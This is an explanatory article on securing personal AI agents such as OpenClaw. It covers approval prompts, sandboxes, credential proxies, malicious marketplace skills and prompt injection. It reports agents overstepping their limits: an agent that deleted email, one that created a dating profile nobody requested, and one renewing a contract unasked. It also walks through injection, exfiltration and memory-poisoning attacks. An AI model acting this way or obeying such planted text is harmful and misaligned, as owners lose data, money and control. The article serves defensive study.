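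People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% in the group with the reviewing model and 40% in the group with standing rules. The errors in the reviewing-model group came from the participants' approvals, since the model referred all seven excessive actions to them and they approved 46%.

The poor result for standing rules is more surprising. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants were no better at rejecting excessive actions in the prompts that remained.

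The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are. Nobody could lose real money or files, and a user might welcome some of the excessive actions. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. The comparison between groups is also less reliable than the totals, since Yan recruited some extra participants only for the standing-rules group.

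### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, but someone who works with an agent all day may see hundreds. Each prompt that turns out to be harmless makes the next seem less worth reading, an effect called approval fatigue. Researchers have found a similar effect with security warnings in general. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people pay less attention to these warnings the more often they see them.

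The most direct evidence on agents comes from a university study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

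Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. A competent agent mostly asks to do sensible things, which a careful user would approve, so the rate does not prove that users approve without thinking. But it does mean refusals are rare, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

Many users respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and some reports involved both. Because these are reports of problems, they can't be used to estimate how many people run agents this way without incident.

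Approval prompts that seem pointless add to users' irritation. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts about OpenClaw, quotes a user who thought a job had finished, then found that everything had stalled on a request to approve an action already on the allowed list.

People who turn off approval prompts may still watch the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. This can be sensible for a programmer who is watching the screen and can restore an earlier version of the code, but it works poorly when an agent handles email while its owner is out, since the messages were already gone by the time Yue reached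 her computer.

Agent tools would probably do more good by asking for approval less often, and only for actions that matter, than by asking about everything. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People evidently have some attention for approval requests if routine ones don't use it up. The researchers recommend making it clearer which actions a user can undo. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a person who has clicked "yes" 20 times may just be tired.

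OpenClaw has partly fixed the problem of approval prompts that give too little information. Developers can now have their tools supply a plain description of what an action affects, such as the amount and recipient of a payment or the number of people who will receive an email, and the prompt displays it. OpenClaw does not try to infer this information from a command's text, so the owner still has to interpret any terminal command that lacks a description.

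Three practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed no longer rely on permission prompts for routine work. They pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled environment, and require extra approval only when it needs to act outside that environment. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in such an environment.

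## Limiting access to files, networks and accounts

A controlled environment limits which files and networks any command can reach, so nobody has to judge each command correctly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions. They included an order to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect, because the order came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the only dependable defence was to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing request.

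### What a sandbox covers

OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox while the gateway stays outside. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox covers terminal commands and the tools that read, write and edit files, and can include a browser. By default, a sandboxed agent works in a separate folder and cannot see its usual workspace. The owner can give it read-only access to that workspace or let it change files there.

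An owner who turns on the sandbox must also choose which conversations it covers. In "all" mode, every session runs in a sandbox. In "non-main" mode, group chats and channels run in a sandbox, but the main session, where the owner normally talks to the agent, runs outside it on the owner's machine. This mode helps protect against harmful requests from people in a group, but not against a hostile webpage that the owner asks the agent to summarize in the main session. Direct messages share the main session by default, so the agent also handles an approved colleague's private messages outside the sandbox.

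Some settings deliberately let an agent act outside the sandbox. Owners can let it run "elevated" commands, which bypass the sandbox. Another setting lets a sandboxed agent control the browser on the owner's machine, which may be logged in to the owner's accounts. The sandbox also does not protect anything the owner has put inside it. If the invoice assistant's sandbox contains a folder of receipts that it has permission to change, it can delete them.

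Sandboxes in other agent tools cover different things. Claude Code's sandbox restricts terminal commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's file tools, MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points (Anthropic, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*). OpenAI's Codex also limits the files and networks that commands can reach, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running an MCP server inside the sandbox. An owner therefore needs to know which tools run inside a sandbox before relying on it.

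### Host, container, virtual machine or separate device

Without a sandbox, tools run directly on the host (the machine where the owner installed the agent) with the rights of the owner's account. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over the whole simulated system must still get past the software that runs it to reach the host.

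| Where the tools run | What separates them from the owner's other files | What they can still reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the host | Only the limits of the user account | Everything the account can open | One mistake can affect the whole account |
| In a container | The host's kernel | Shared folders and any permitted network | Loose settings or a kernel flaw can undo the separation |
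| In a virtual machine | A separate kernel and the software that runs the machine | Shared folders and any permitted network | It starts more slowly and hides its activity from the host's security software |
| On a separate device | Separate hardware | Its own files, the local network and any account the owner connects | The owner has to buy and maintain another computer |

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. On the user's computer, it can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, but this made the product unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left only code execution inside. OpenClaw divides the work similarly when its sandbox is on.

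Anthropic considers this change only a small loss of security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. But one advantage of the original design was that no program outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions, so hostile text or a careless click could not lead to one. OpenClaw's gateway can grant exceptions if the owner permits elevated commands.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies often install security software on staff computers to detect suspicious activity, but it cannot monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

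Running an agent on a separate device protects the files on the owner's main computer, but not the accounts the owner connects to the agent. Summer Yue's agent ran on a separate Mac mini and still deleted email from her real inbox. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on a laptop, became alarmed at how much it could access, and moved it to a dedicated Mac mini. There the agent had its own email address and its own 1Password account, like a new employee. An agent set up this way can still make mistakes in its own mailbox, but it can't access the owner's private correspondence unless somebody forwards it. OpenAI also runs its own persistent agents in sandboxes and gives them their own identities.

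### Why a container depends on its settings

A container starts with little access, and the owner then adds what the agent needs. In OpenClaw, the owner can mount extra folders from the host to make them available inside the container. If the mount allows writing, the agent's edits change the original files. Mounting an entire home folder for convenience restores much of the access that the container had removed.

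OpenClaw's containers have no network connection by default, which prevents the agent from installing software. To install a missing program from inside the container, the owner has to give the container network access, make its system files writable and let the setup command run with administrator rights. An owner who fixes each error as it appears may relax all three protections for one program and never restore them. Building the program into the container beforehand avoids this.

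Owners also decide how many sessions share a container. OpenClaw creates one container per agent by default, so files from one person's session may be available in another's. A separate container for each session prevents this, but the next session then starts without the earlier files.

OpenClaw's developers have blocked a few dangerous settings. A sandbox cannot use the host's network connection, and it can join another container's network only if the owner turns on an option with "dangerously" in its name. If the standard container image is missing, OpenClaw stops and displays instructions for building it instead of substituting a different one.

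Some people run the whole gateway in a container, which is different from sandboxing the tools. OpenClaw's *Docker* recommends running the gateway this way for people who want an isolated installation they can throw away. The tool sandbox is still off by default, so the agent's commands run in the same container as the gateway and its stored credentials. The container protects the rest of the computer but does not keep the agent away from those credentials.

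A folder the agent is permitted to use can contain a link to a file outside it. Anthropic found that the software has to follow such links before deciding whether the agent may open a file. Otherwise, the agent can get past even a well-configured boundary.

### Outbound network rules

An agent that has read a private file can do less harm if it cannot send the contents out. Outbound rules, also called egress controls, restrict which outside addresses a program may contact. Usually, the agent's environment has no direct route to the internet and connects only to a proxy, which blocks any destination not on an allowlist. Removing the direct route is as important as the allowlist, because a program that can reach the internet another way can bypass the proxy.

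These rules also work when the reason for an agent's connection is unclear. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* describes agents running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model that tried to contact invented Alibaba Cloud addresses, and nobody outside Alibaba knows why. The model cannot open a connection without a tool, so the guide recommends cutting the tools off from the network and leaving the model on a local connection.

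Mark Bartlett, who wrote the guide, tested several ways of limiting an agent's access on Linux and found that two failed without warning. One appeared to cut off the network but let all traffic through. The other, a firewall rule meant for the agent's account, interfered with every other user's connections. An owner who only reads the configuration would miss both faults, so it is worth testing whether the system blocks a forbidden connection.

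An allowlist can also work as designed and still let data out. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's service, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account on the same service. The hostile file supplied the attacker's key, and the proxy checked only the destination.

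Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to its service and accepts only those carrying the session's token. The company now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. For example, allowing a file-sharing service may let an agent upload documents to a stranger's account as well as download them from the owner's. The flaw in this case was in the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had built itself, and not in the virtual machine.

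### Keeping keys away from the agent

An agent needs credentials, such as a key, to use most online accounts. The simplest method is to give the agent the key, but someone can then trick the agent into revealing it. OpenClaw's sandbox reduces this risk by not passing on the host's environment variables, where programs often store keys. But if a skill needs a key, the owner has to put it in the sandbox, where the agent's commands may be able to read it.

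Credential injection lets an agent use a key without possessing it. Suppose the invoice assistant needs to check which bills the firm has paid:

1. The owner stores the real key for the payment service in a vault outside the sandbox and specifies which address may receive it.
2. The agent gets a placeholder, a string that is worthless by itself.
3. The agent asks for the list of payments and includes the placeholder where the key would normally go.
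4. A separate proxy receives the request, checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The payment service answers, and the proxy returns the answer to the agent without the key.

onecli is an open-source example that combines such a proxy with a built-in vault. The destination check in step 4 is essential. Without it, a deceived agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server and the proxy would helpfully add the real key. The proxy also has to open encrypted requests in order to change them, so it can see everything the agent sends and receives through it. Anyone who takes over the proxy may gain every key it can use.

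When a proxy adds the key to an agent's requests, the agent cannot leak the key but can still misuse the account. If the firm's key allows payments, a deceived agent can ask the proxy to make one, and the request will succeed. The key's permissions therefore have to be narrow. If the payment service offers a key that only allows viewing past payments, the service will refuse any other request made with that key.

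A key should also expire soon, so that a leaked copy does not work for months. In Cowork, the user's main credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a token that has fewer rights and works only for that session, and the user can cancel it without losing their own login.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 improved how the software handles credentials. According to TechSpot, it masks requests for passwords and keys so that these secrets never enter the chat history or the text the model reads. It can also get secrets through an optional connection to 1Password and restrict the agent to files in its workspace.

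OpenClaw's new setup process is also stricter about exposed gateways. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that if a network installation would be open to outsiders without authentication, setup stops before changing anything on the machine. Setup also tests the user's chosen AI account or key before saving it.

The Register's reviewer criticised the release because the sandbox is still off by default and OpenClaw does not encrypt the secrets it stores on disk. The reviewer concluded that the project had made the software accessible to more people without making it secure by default.

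The lack of encryption matters most if someone steals the computer or copies its disk. Encryption would be a weaker defence against a deceived agent, because the gateway has to unlock the secrets whenever it needs them, often with nobody present, and an agent with the same rights might be able to unlock them too. Without encryption or a sandbox, though, the agent may only need to open a file. Masking doesn't solve this, because it hides the password in the conversation but leaves it on the disk.

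Some of the new features also offer less protection than their names suggest. The release added shared sessions, in which an administrator decides whether another person can read, suggest changes or take part, but the developers say these controls are not a security boundary. An incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript, but the model provider still receives every message and the agent's tools can still write files. Pogorelec also notes that the browser app starts faster by keeping an unencrypted copy of part of the transcript, which is a concern on a shared computer.

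Later versions do not seem to have changed the sandbox default, which the project's current documentation still lists as off. *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (Mohammed, 2026) found that an agent running on version 2026.9.3 could read, change and delete files outside its workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's built-in audit flagged the combination of web access and a disabled sandbox as critical. The test covered one user's installation with a small local model, but the result fits the documented default. The summary of the October release, *v2026.10.1* (OpenClaw, 2026), highlights skill discovery, MCP apps and full backups, but does not mention the sandbox or the encryption of secrets.

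### NanoClaw and NemoClaw

NanoClaw and NemoClaw both put more emphasis on isolation than OpenClaw does. NanoClaw is a smaller alternative to OpenClaw that runs agents in containers as part of its basic design. VentureBeat judged that NanoClaw has a smaller attack surface (fewer parts that an attacker could target) than OpenClaw 2.0 and may suit organisations that want a narrower boundary.

Nvidia's NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent, appeals to people who want OpenClaw's many features and already have skills and settings for it. The wrapper doesn't fix flaws in the agent's code, but it limits what an attacker can reach through them. It is useful because it sits outside the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's code being sound. The hostile blog post *OpenClaw Threat*, from flyingpenguin, is too dismissive when it lists the wrapper among the signs of hype around a product whose flaws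 are "baked in".

| | OpenClaw | NanoClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Broad set of features with an optional sandbox | Smaller program built around containers | Restricted environment around an existing agent |
| Where isolation comes from | The owner turns it on | The basic design | The wrapper |
| Main attraction | Most features and flexibility | Narrower boundary | Isolation without replacing the agent |

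Both designs still require careful settings. If an owner gives an agent permission to delete messages in a mailbox, running the agent in a container does not prevent it from deleting them. The same is true of shared folders and permitted websites. The main advantage of built-in isolation is that it applies even if the owner changes no settings.

### Who should set the limits

Peter Steinberger has defended OpenClaw's demanding setup as a way to make people learn about risks such as AI mistakes and prompt injection. He told the news agency AFP in March that he "purposefully didn't make it simpler so people would stop and read and understand", according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). A project maintainer known as Shadow had earlier warned on Discord that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line.

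Wendi Whitmore, the chief security intelligence officer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said it was "pretty unrealistic" to expect users to create their own safeguards. She thinks people try a new technology first and ask how to protect their data later. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's documentation warns about security, but that the average user is unlikely to fully understand such complex problems.

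The critics have the better case. A difficult installation keeps some beginners out, but completing it doesn't show that a person can use the software safely. Many of the people who exposed their control panels had rented a cloud server and set up a proxy. Yue works on AI safety professionally and still relied on an instruction that the agent lost. By April, the project claimed more than three million users, and most of them probably had not studied prompt injection before using it.

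Steinberger's argument also applies less well to the current product. OpenClaw simplified the setup in version 2.0, so new users meet fewer of the obstacles that were supposed to make them stop and read, but the sandbox is still off.

A stronger argument for leaving the sandbox off is that isolation makes an agent less useful. Shea-Blymyer describes this as the basic tension in such systems, because more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. A newcomer whose agent cannot access any files or install a program may decide that it is broken, or disable the sandbox and never turn it back on.

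In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) argue that agents of this kind are "insecure by default" because their design combines untrusted text, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to the computer in one loop. They want developers to treat this as a software engineering problem. On this view, educating users cannot replace changing the design, because even a well-informed owner cannot check every text the agent reads.

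Anthropic's experience suggests that a boundary need not make an agent more annoying to use. When it added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic decided to keep the boundary always on in Cowork because it reasoned that office workers, who are mostly not programmers, should not have to judge terminal commands.

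OpenClaw's setup process already refuses to expose a gateway to the network without authentication, even if the owner has not read the warnings. Its developers could protect files in a similar way by turning the sandbox on for new installations and asking the owner which folders to share. Experienced users could still choose to switch the sandbox off.

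## Skills and plugins from third parties

An owner who has limited who can message the agent, which commands it can run and which files it can access can still install a harmful skill, because a skill adds someone else's instructions to the agent. Most OpenClaw skills come from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. According to the software security company Snyk (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there in early February 2026. The publisher needed only one text file of instructions, and nobody reviewed it before publication.

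### How a skill reaches the model

To install a skill, the owner runs a command that downloads its folder into the agent's workspace. When the next session starts, OpenClaw adds the skill's name, description and location to the agent's standing instructions. If the model judges that the description fits a task, it reads the skill's full instructions. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes this as loading in stages, which keeps the text short. But the model still receives the publisher's description in every session, even if the agent never uses the skill.

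When two skills have the same name, the one in the workspace takes priority over the one supplied with OpenClaw. A downloaded skill can therefore replace a built-in one. Plugins, which add features to OpenClaw itself, can also include skills. The browser plugin, for example, includes instructions for multi-step browsing. An owner who enables a plugin for one feature also accepts any instructions that come with it.

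Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw gives a loaded skill the same trust as the operator. The reason is practical, since a skill is only useful if the model follows its instructions, and a model that treated them like text on a webpage should ignore them. In effect, the framework treats installation as the owner's approval of everything in the skill's folder. OpenClaw's documentation tells owners to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code" and read them before enabling them, but the software does not treat a skill as untrusted once it has loaded.

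A malicious skill doesn't need a flaw in OpenClaw, because it can use the software as its developers designed it. Only 28 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied concern the distribution of skills and plugins, but advisories describe faults in the software, so that count doesn't measure how common malicious skills are.

### Why a skill is not like a phone app

A phone's operating system can enforce an app's declared permissions because each app is a separate program. A weather skill, by contrast, is only text that the agent reads, and the same agent may also handle the owner's mail.

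A skill's file can list the programs, keys and settings it requires. OpenClaw uses this list only to decide whether the skill can load, for example by checking that a program is present. A skill that lists nothing can always load. Once loaded, a skill can direct the agent to use any tool the agent has, whatever its file lists. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, concludes that installing a skill gives that skill complete control over the agent's identity, including accounts where the agent is already logged in.

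Keys have a similar problem. If the owner supplies a key for one skill, OpenClaw makes it available to the whole process for that run, not just to that skill, and removes it afterwards.

A new field in the skill's file would not be enough to give OpenClaw phone-style permissions. A phone's operating system can identify which app made a request. OpenClaw receives tool calls from a model that processes the owner's message and possibly several skills as one text, so it can't reliably identify which of them led to a call.

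### Malicious skills

Koi Security (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, which it disclosed on 1 February. The researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters, among other things. Their instructions listed another program as a prerequisite, which was malware that could steal passwords and other sensitive data.

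*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a fake requirement of this kind in 607 of them (86.3%). Limits on the agent don't stop a program that the owner installs by hand.

One skill outside the main campaign posed as a weather tool. It read the file where the agent stored its keys and sent the contents to an external address. A phone app normally cannot open another program's private files.

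By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including fake security scanners. The number had more than doubled, but ClawHub had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills on 5 February and confirmed 76 as malicious. This is much lower than Koi's count, but Snyk included only skills that a person had reviewed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk's technical report, says the researchers did not have time to review every skill their tools had flagged. Snyk counted 1,467 skills with any kind of security flaw. Its headline calls these "malicious payloads", although they include skills that are not malicious but store a key insecurely.

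### Careless skills

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that 283 skills mishandled credentials. It describes them as working, popular skills and "not active malware". Their instructions make the agent handle keys, passwords or card numbers as plain text, which sends these secrets to the model provider and can leave them in logs. One skill that gives the agent an email address includes an instruction to share an inbox link containing the key, so anyone who later reads that chat can open the inbox.

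Careless skills are not always easy to tell from malicious ones. One shopping skill that Snyk classed as careless asks for the user's full card number and security code, then offers to save them in the agent's memory after the first purchase. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, lists the same skill among 49 it rates as likely malicious. The two audits differ mainly about the author's purpose, which may not be clear from the instructions alone. This matters because a marketplace should ban an author who intends to steal but can ask a careless one to rewrite the skill.

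| Scan | Date in 2026 | Skills scanned | What the scan counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February | 2,857 | Malicious skills, each validated by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi Security | 16 February | More than 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (under 8%) |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by a person | 76 (1.9%) |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 | Skills with at least one critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
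| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 | Skills with any flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 | Skills that mishandle credentials | 283 (7.1%) |

Snyk says in one article that all 3,984 skills in its sample came from ClawHub, but in the other it says they came from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh. The percentages may therefore not apply exactly to ClawHub.

### Cisco's test of one skill

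Chang, Narajala and Habler of the technology company Cisco tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" with OpenClaw. Their scanner found nine problems, two critical and five of high severity. The skill contained instructions for the agent to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author without the user noticing. The instructions also told the agent to bypass its safety guidelines and send the data without asking.

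Somebody had inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the marketplace.

Chang and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". The test is good evidence that OpenClaw did not protect its user from this skill, but testing a single skill can't show how common such cases are. Cisco's article does not say who made the skill or why, and the article also announced Cisco's own skill scanner.

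### What marketplace scanning can catch

In February, OpenClaw began sending every skill published on ClawHub to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus engines. ClawHub packs the skill into one file and calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if the contents change. If VirusTotal has no analysis for that fingerprint, it examines the whole file, and a language model summarises what the code does. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks the download. It repeats the scan every day.

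OpenClaw called the arrangement "not a silver bullet". Antivirus software recognises known malware, but a written instruction for an agent to forward private files contains no malware. The project's new lead security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, had earlier shown how outsiders could get into exposed copies of OpenClaw.

By June, ClawHub was checking skills before publication instead of afterwards. It had added SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia that looks for risky instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. A model rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own code checks.

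*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared these scanners on 67,453 skills collected on 31 May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but all three agreed on only 468. Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners examine different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. Of the 25,504 rated suspicious, SkillSpector flagged about three quarters and VirusTotal about one in eight. A marketplace that relied on only one of these two scanners would therefore have missed most of the skills in one of the categories.

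The 206 malicious ratings amount to 0.3% of the skills, far below the share Koi found in February. The difference does not prove that ClawHub became that much safer, because Koi's researcher validated each finding, whereas a language model produced these ratings. Koc and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as established fact. The set also contains only skills that were public at the time, so it would leave out any that ClawHub had already removed.

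The suspicious rating covers 37.8% of the skills, including many whose only fault is that they need broad access or explain it poorly. Owners who see the warning that often will probably stop paying attention to it, as people do with approval prompts. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub flags 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between the scanners probably explain this gap as much as differences between the skills do.

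Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* reports malicious skills that evaded ClawHub's automated scanners and then installed password-stealing malware or committed financial fraud. A skill can also fetch part of its instructions from another website each time it runs, so the publisher can change those instructions after the scan without changing the skill itself. Snyk found skills that fetch instructions this way among 2.9% of all ClawHub skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones.

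ClawHub later added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. The scanner cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent fixes the problem. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that each skill now has a risk level, which describes how much the skill can do, and a separate status, which tells the owner how to respond. A skill that posts to the owner's accounts may need review simply because it can act in the owner's name. OpenClaw says the audits do not guarantee that a skill is safe.

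### Signatures and fixed versions

A digital signature can show that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the holder is honest. Signing was still a proposal at ClawHub at the end of May, and the later description of its audits does not mention signatures.

Some plugin packages come with a fingerprint that OpenClaw can compare with the downloaded file. A match means the owner received the file ClawHub has on record, but a malicious plugin would also match its own fingerprint.

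Owners can also pin a skill, which means keeping one version and refusing updates. This protects them if an honest publisher later sells the skill or loses control of the account. Pinning doesn't help if the skill was harmful from the start, and it also blocks fixes. If the skill takes instructions from a website, the content of that site can still change.

### Who published a skill, and what it declares

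*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later figure, possibly because the two companies counted removed or repeated skills differently. Before the attacks, ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities, so it could not tell these accounts from those of honest newcomers.

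ClawHub has since introduced a process for organisations to claim their names, and its staff can give publishers "trusted" or "official" status, according to Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*. These checks make it harder to impersonate a publisher or to return under a new name after a ban. But a known publisher can still make a risky skill. ClawHub rated a skill for controlling Roku televisions as suspicious, even though an OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it could receive commands in ways that were poorly disclosed.

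Every published skill now has a Skill Card, which lists its publisher, its source, what it can do and what the scan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying the publisher's description. ClawHub also checks whether a skill uses a key missing from its declaration. These checks can expose a false or incomplete description before installation, but the declaration does not limit what the skill can make the agent do.

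A skill's publisher has to fix any flaws found in it, because ClawHub does not maintain other people's code. Owners can also install skills directly from a code repository, which bypasses the marketplace's checks.

Owners who want enforced limits can create a separate agent for a skill they do not fully trust. OpenClaw lets them choose which skills each agent may use, so the new agent can have only that skill, a few tools and a sandbox. For example, an owner could run a weather skill in an agent with no mail account or stored keys, so the skill would have no emails or keys to steal.

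## When an agent misuses access it was rightly given

An agent with no mail account or stored keys can do little harm, but many useful tasks require both. An invoice assistant must read mail from strangers and, if it pays bills, spend the firm's money. The controls described so far check who sent a request, which tool or command the agent tries to use, and what that tool can access. These controls can all work correctly while the agent does something its owner never wanted.

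OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes an invoice agent that finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The firm's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount. But renewing the subscription commits the firm to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to do that.

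A payment system can check the vendor and amount in a request but not its purpose, because the request looks the same whether the idea came from the owner, a stranger's email or the model's own reasoning. An employee in the agent's position would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because its rules cover only invoices.

### Prompt injection from mail and web pages

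Prompt injection lets an outsider decide what an agent uses its access for, by putting hostile text in an email, webpage, document or image that the agent reads. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its own permissions.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and that the same ability causes this weakness.

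Ordinary programs have a similar problem, because an attacker can place code where a program expects data, and the processor may run it. Operating systems reduce this risk by marking areas of memory as data, so that nothing in them can run. Pirch and colleagues note that language models have no reliable equivalent.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measured how often injected text makes agents misuse their privileges. Researchers gave four models 100 ordinary requests and combined each request with five injected texts, making 500 attacks per model. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agents chose one step at a time. The average fell to 79.05% when they wrote a plan first, apparently because the plan helped them keep to the original request. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following an attacker's complex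 instructions. The attacks were carefully crafted and the models are now old, so the rates may not apply to cruder attacks or current models.

Some companies sell filters that are supposed to detect injected text. Willison distrusts claims that these filters catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. Attackers can reword a message and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who sent 50 emails would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

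### Injected text that stays in memory

OpenClaw reloads an agent's memory files when a new session starts. If the agent saves a stranger's claim in these files, the claim returns in later sessions as background information. This is called memory poisoning, and it can cause harm long after the agent read the original message.

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, first tested whether a saved note affects unrelated work. They put a harmless note in an agent's memory, telling it to add a short review of risks to its documents, and gave it 30 office tasks. The agent added the review in 14 of them. It never did so without the note, or when the user's instructions overruled the note. A rule in memory against unrequested additions reduced the number to four, but an owner would have to think of such a rule in advance.

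The researchers then tested attacks that took place over two sessions. In the first, the agent came across an outsider's message during a legitimate task and could save it to memory as a useful update. In the second, the agent started with the resulting memory and received an ordinary request, and the attacker did nothing more. In two scenarios, the attack aimed to make the agent send an extra copy of an email or chat message to a destination the attacker chose. In the other two, it aimed to make the agent take information from the wrong source. Across four models, 372 of 480 attacks succeeded.

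The extra copies are hard to notice because the agent also does what the owner asked. A permission check does not stop them if the owner has allowed the agent to send messages. Owners can open OpenClaw's memory files and delete suspicious notes, but a note about where to send reports may look like an instruction they once gave.

### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also go beyond its task even when nobody has tried to deceive it. Li and colleagues call this "harmful misoperation" and attribute it to vague requests and incomplete information. The model has to guess what the owner wants, and the agent may delete or send something before the owner can correct the guess.

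Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do, and told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent created a profile for Luo on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates. Luo had not directed it to do this, according to *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. He was looking for love, but said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

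A permission check would probably have allowed the agent to create a dating profile for Luo, since Luo had told it to join other platforms. But a person given the same instruction would probably have asked before describing Luo to strangers. Requiring approval for new accounts would have given Luo a chance to refuse.

AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile that used a Malaysian model's photos without her consent. This seems to be human misuse. The woman had no AI agent, and a professor of digital innovation told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her photos.

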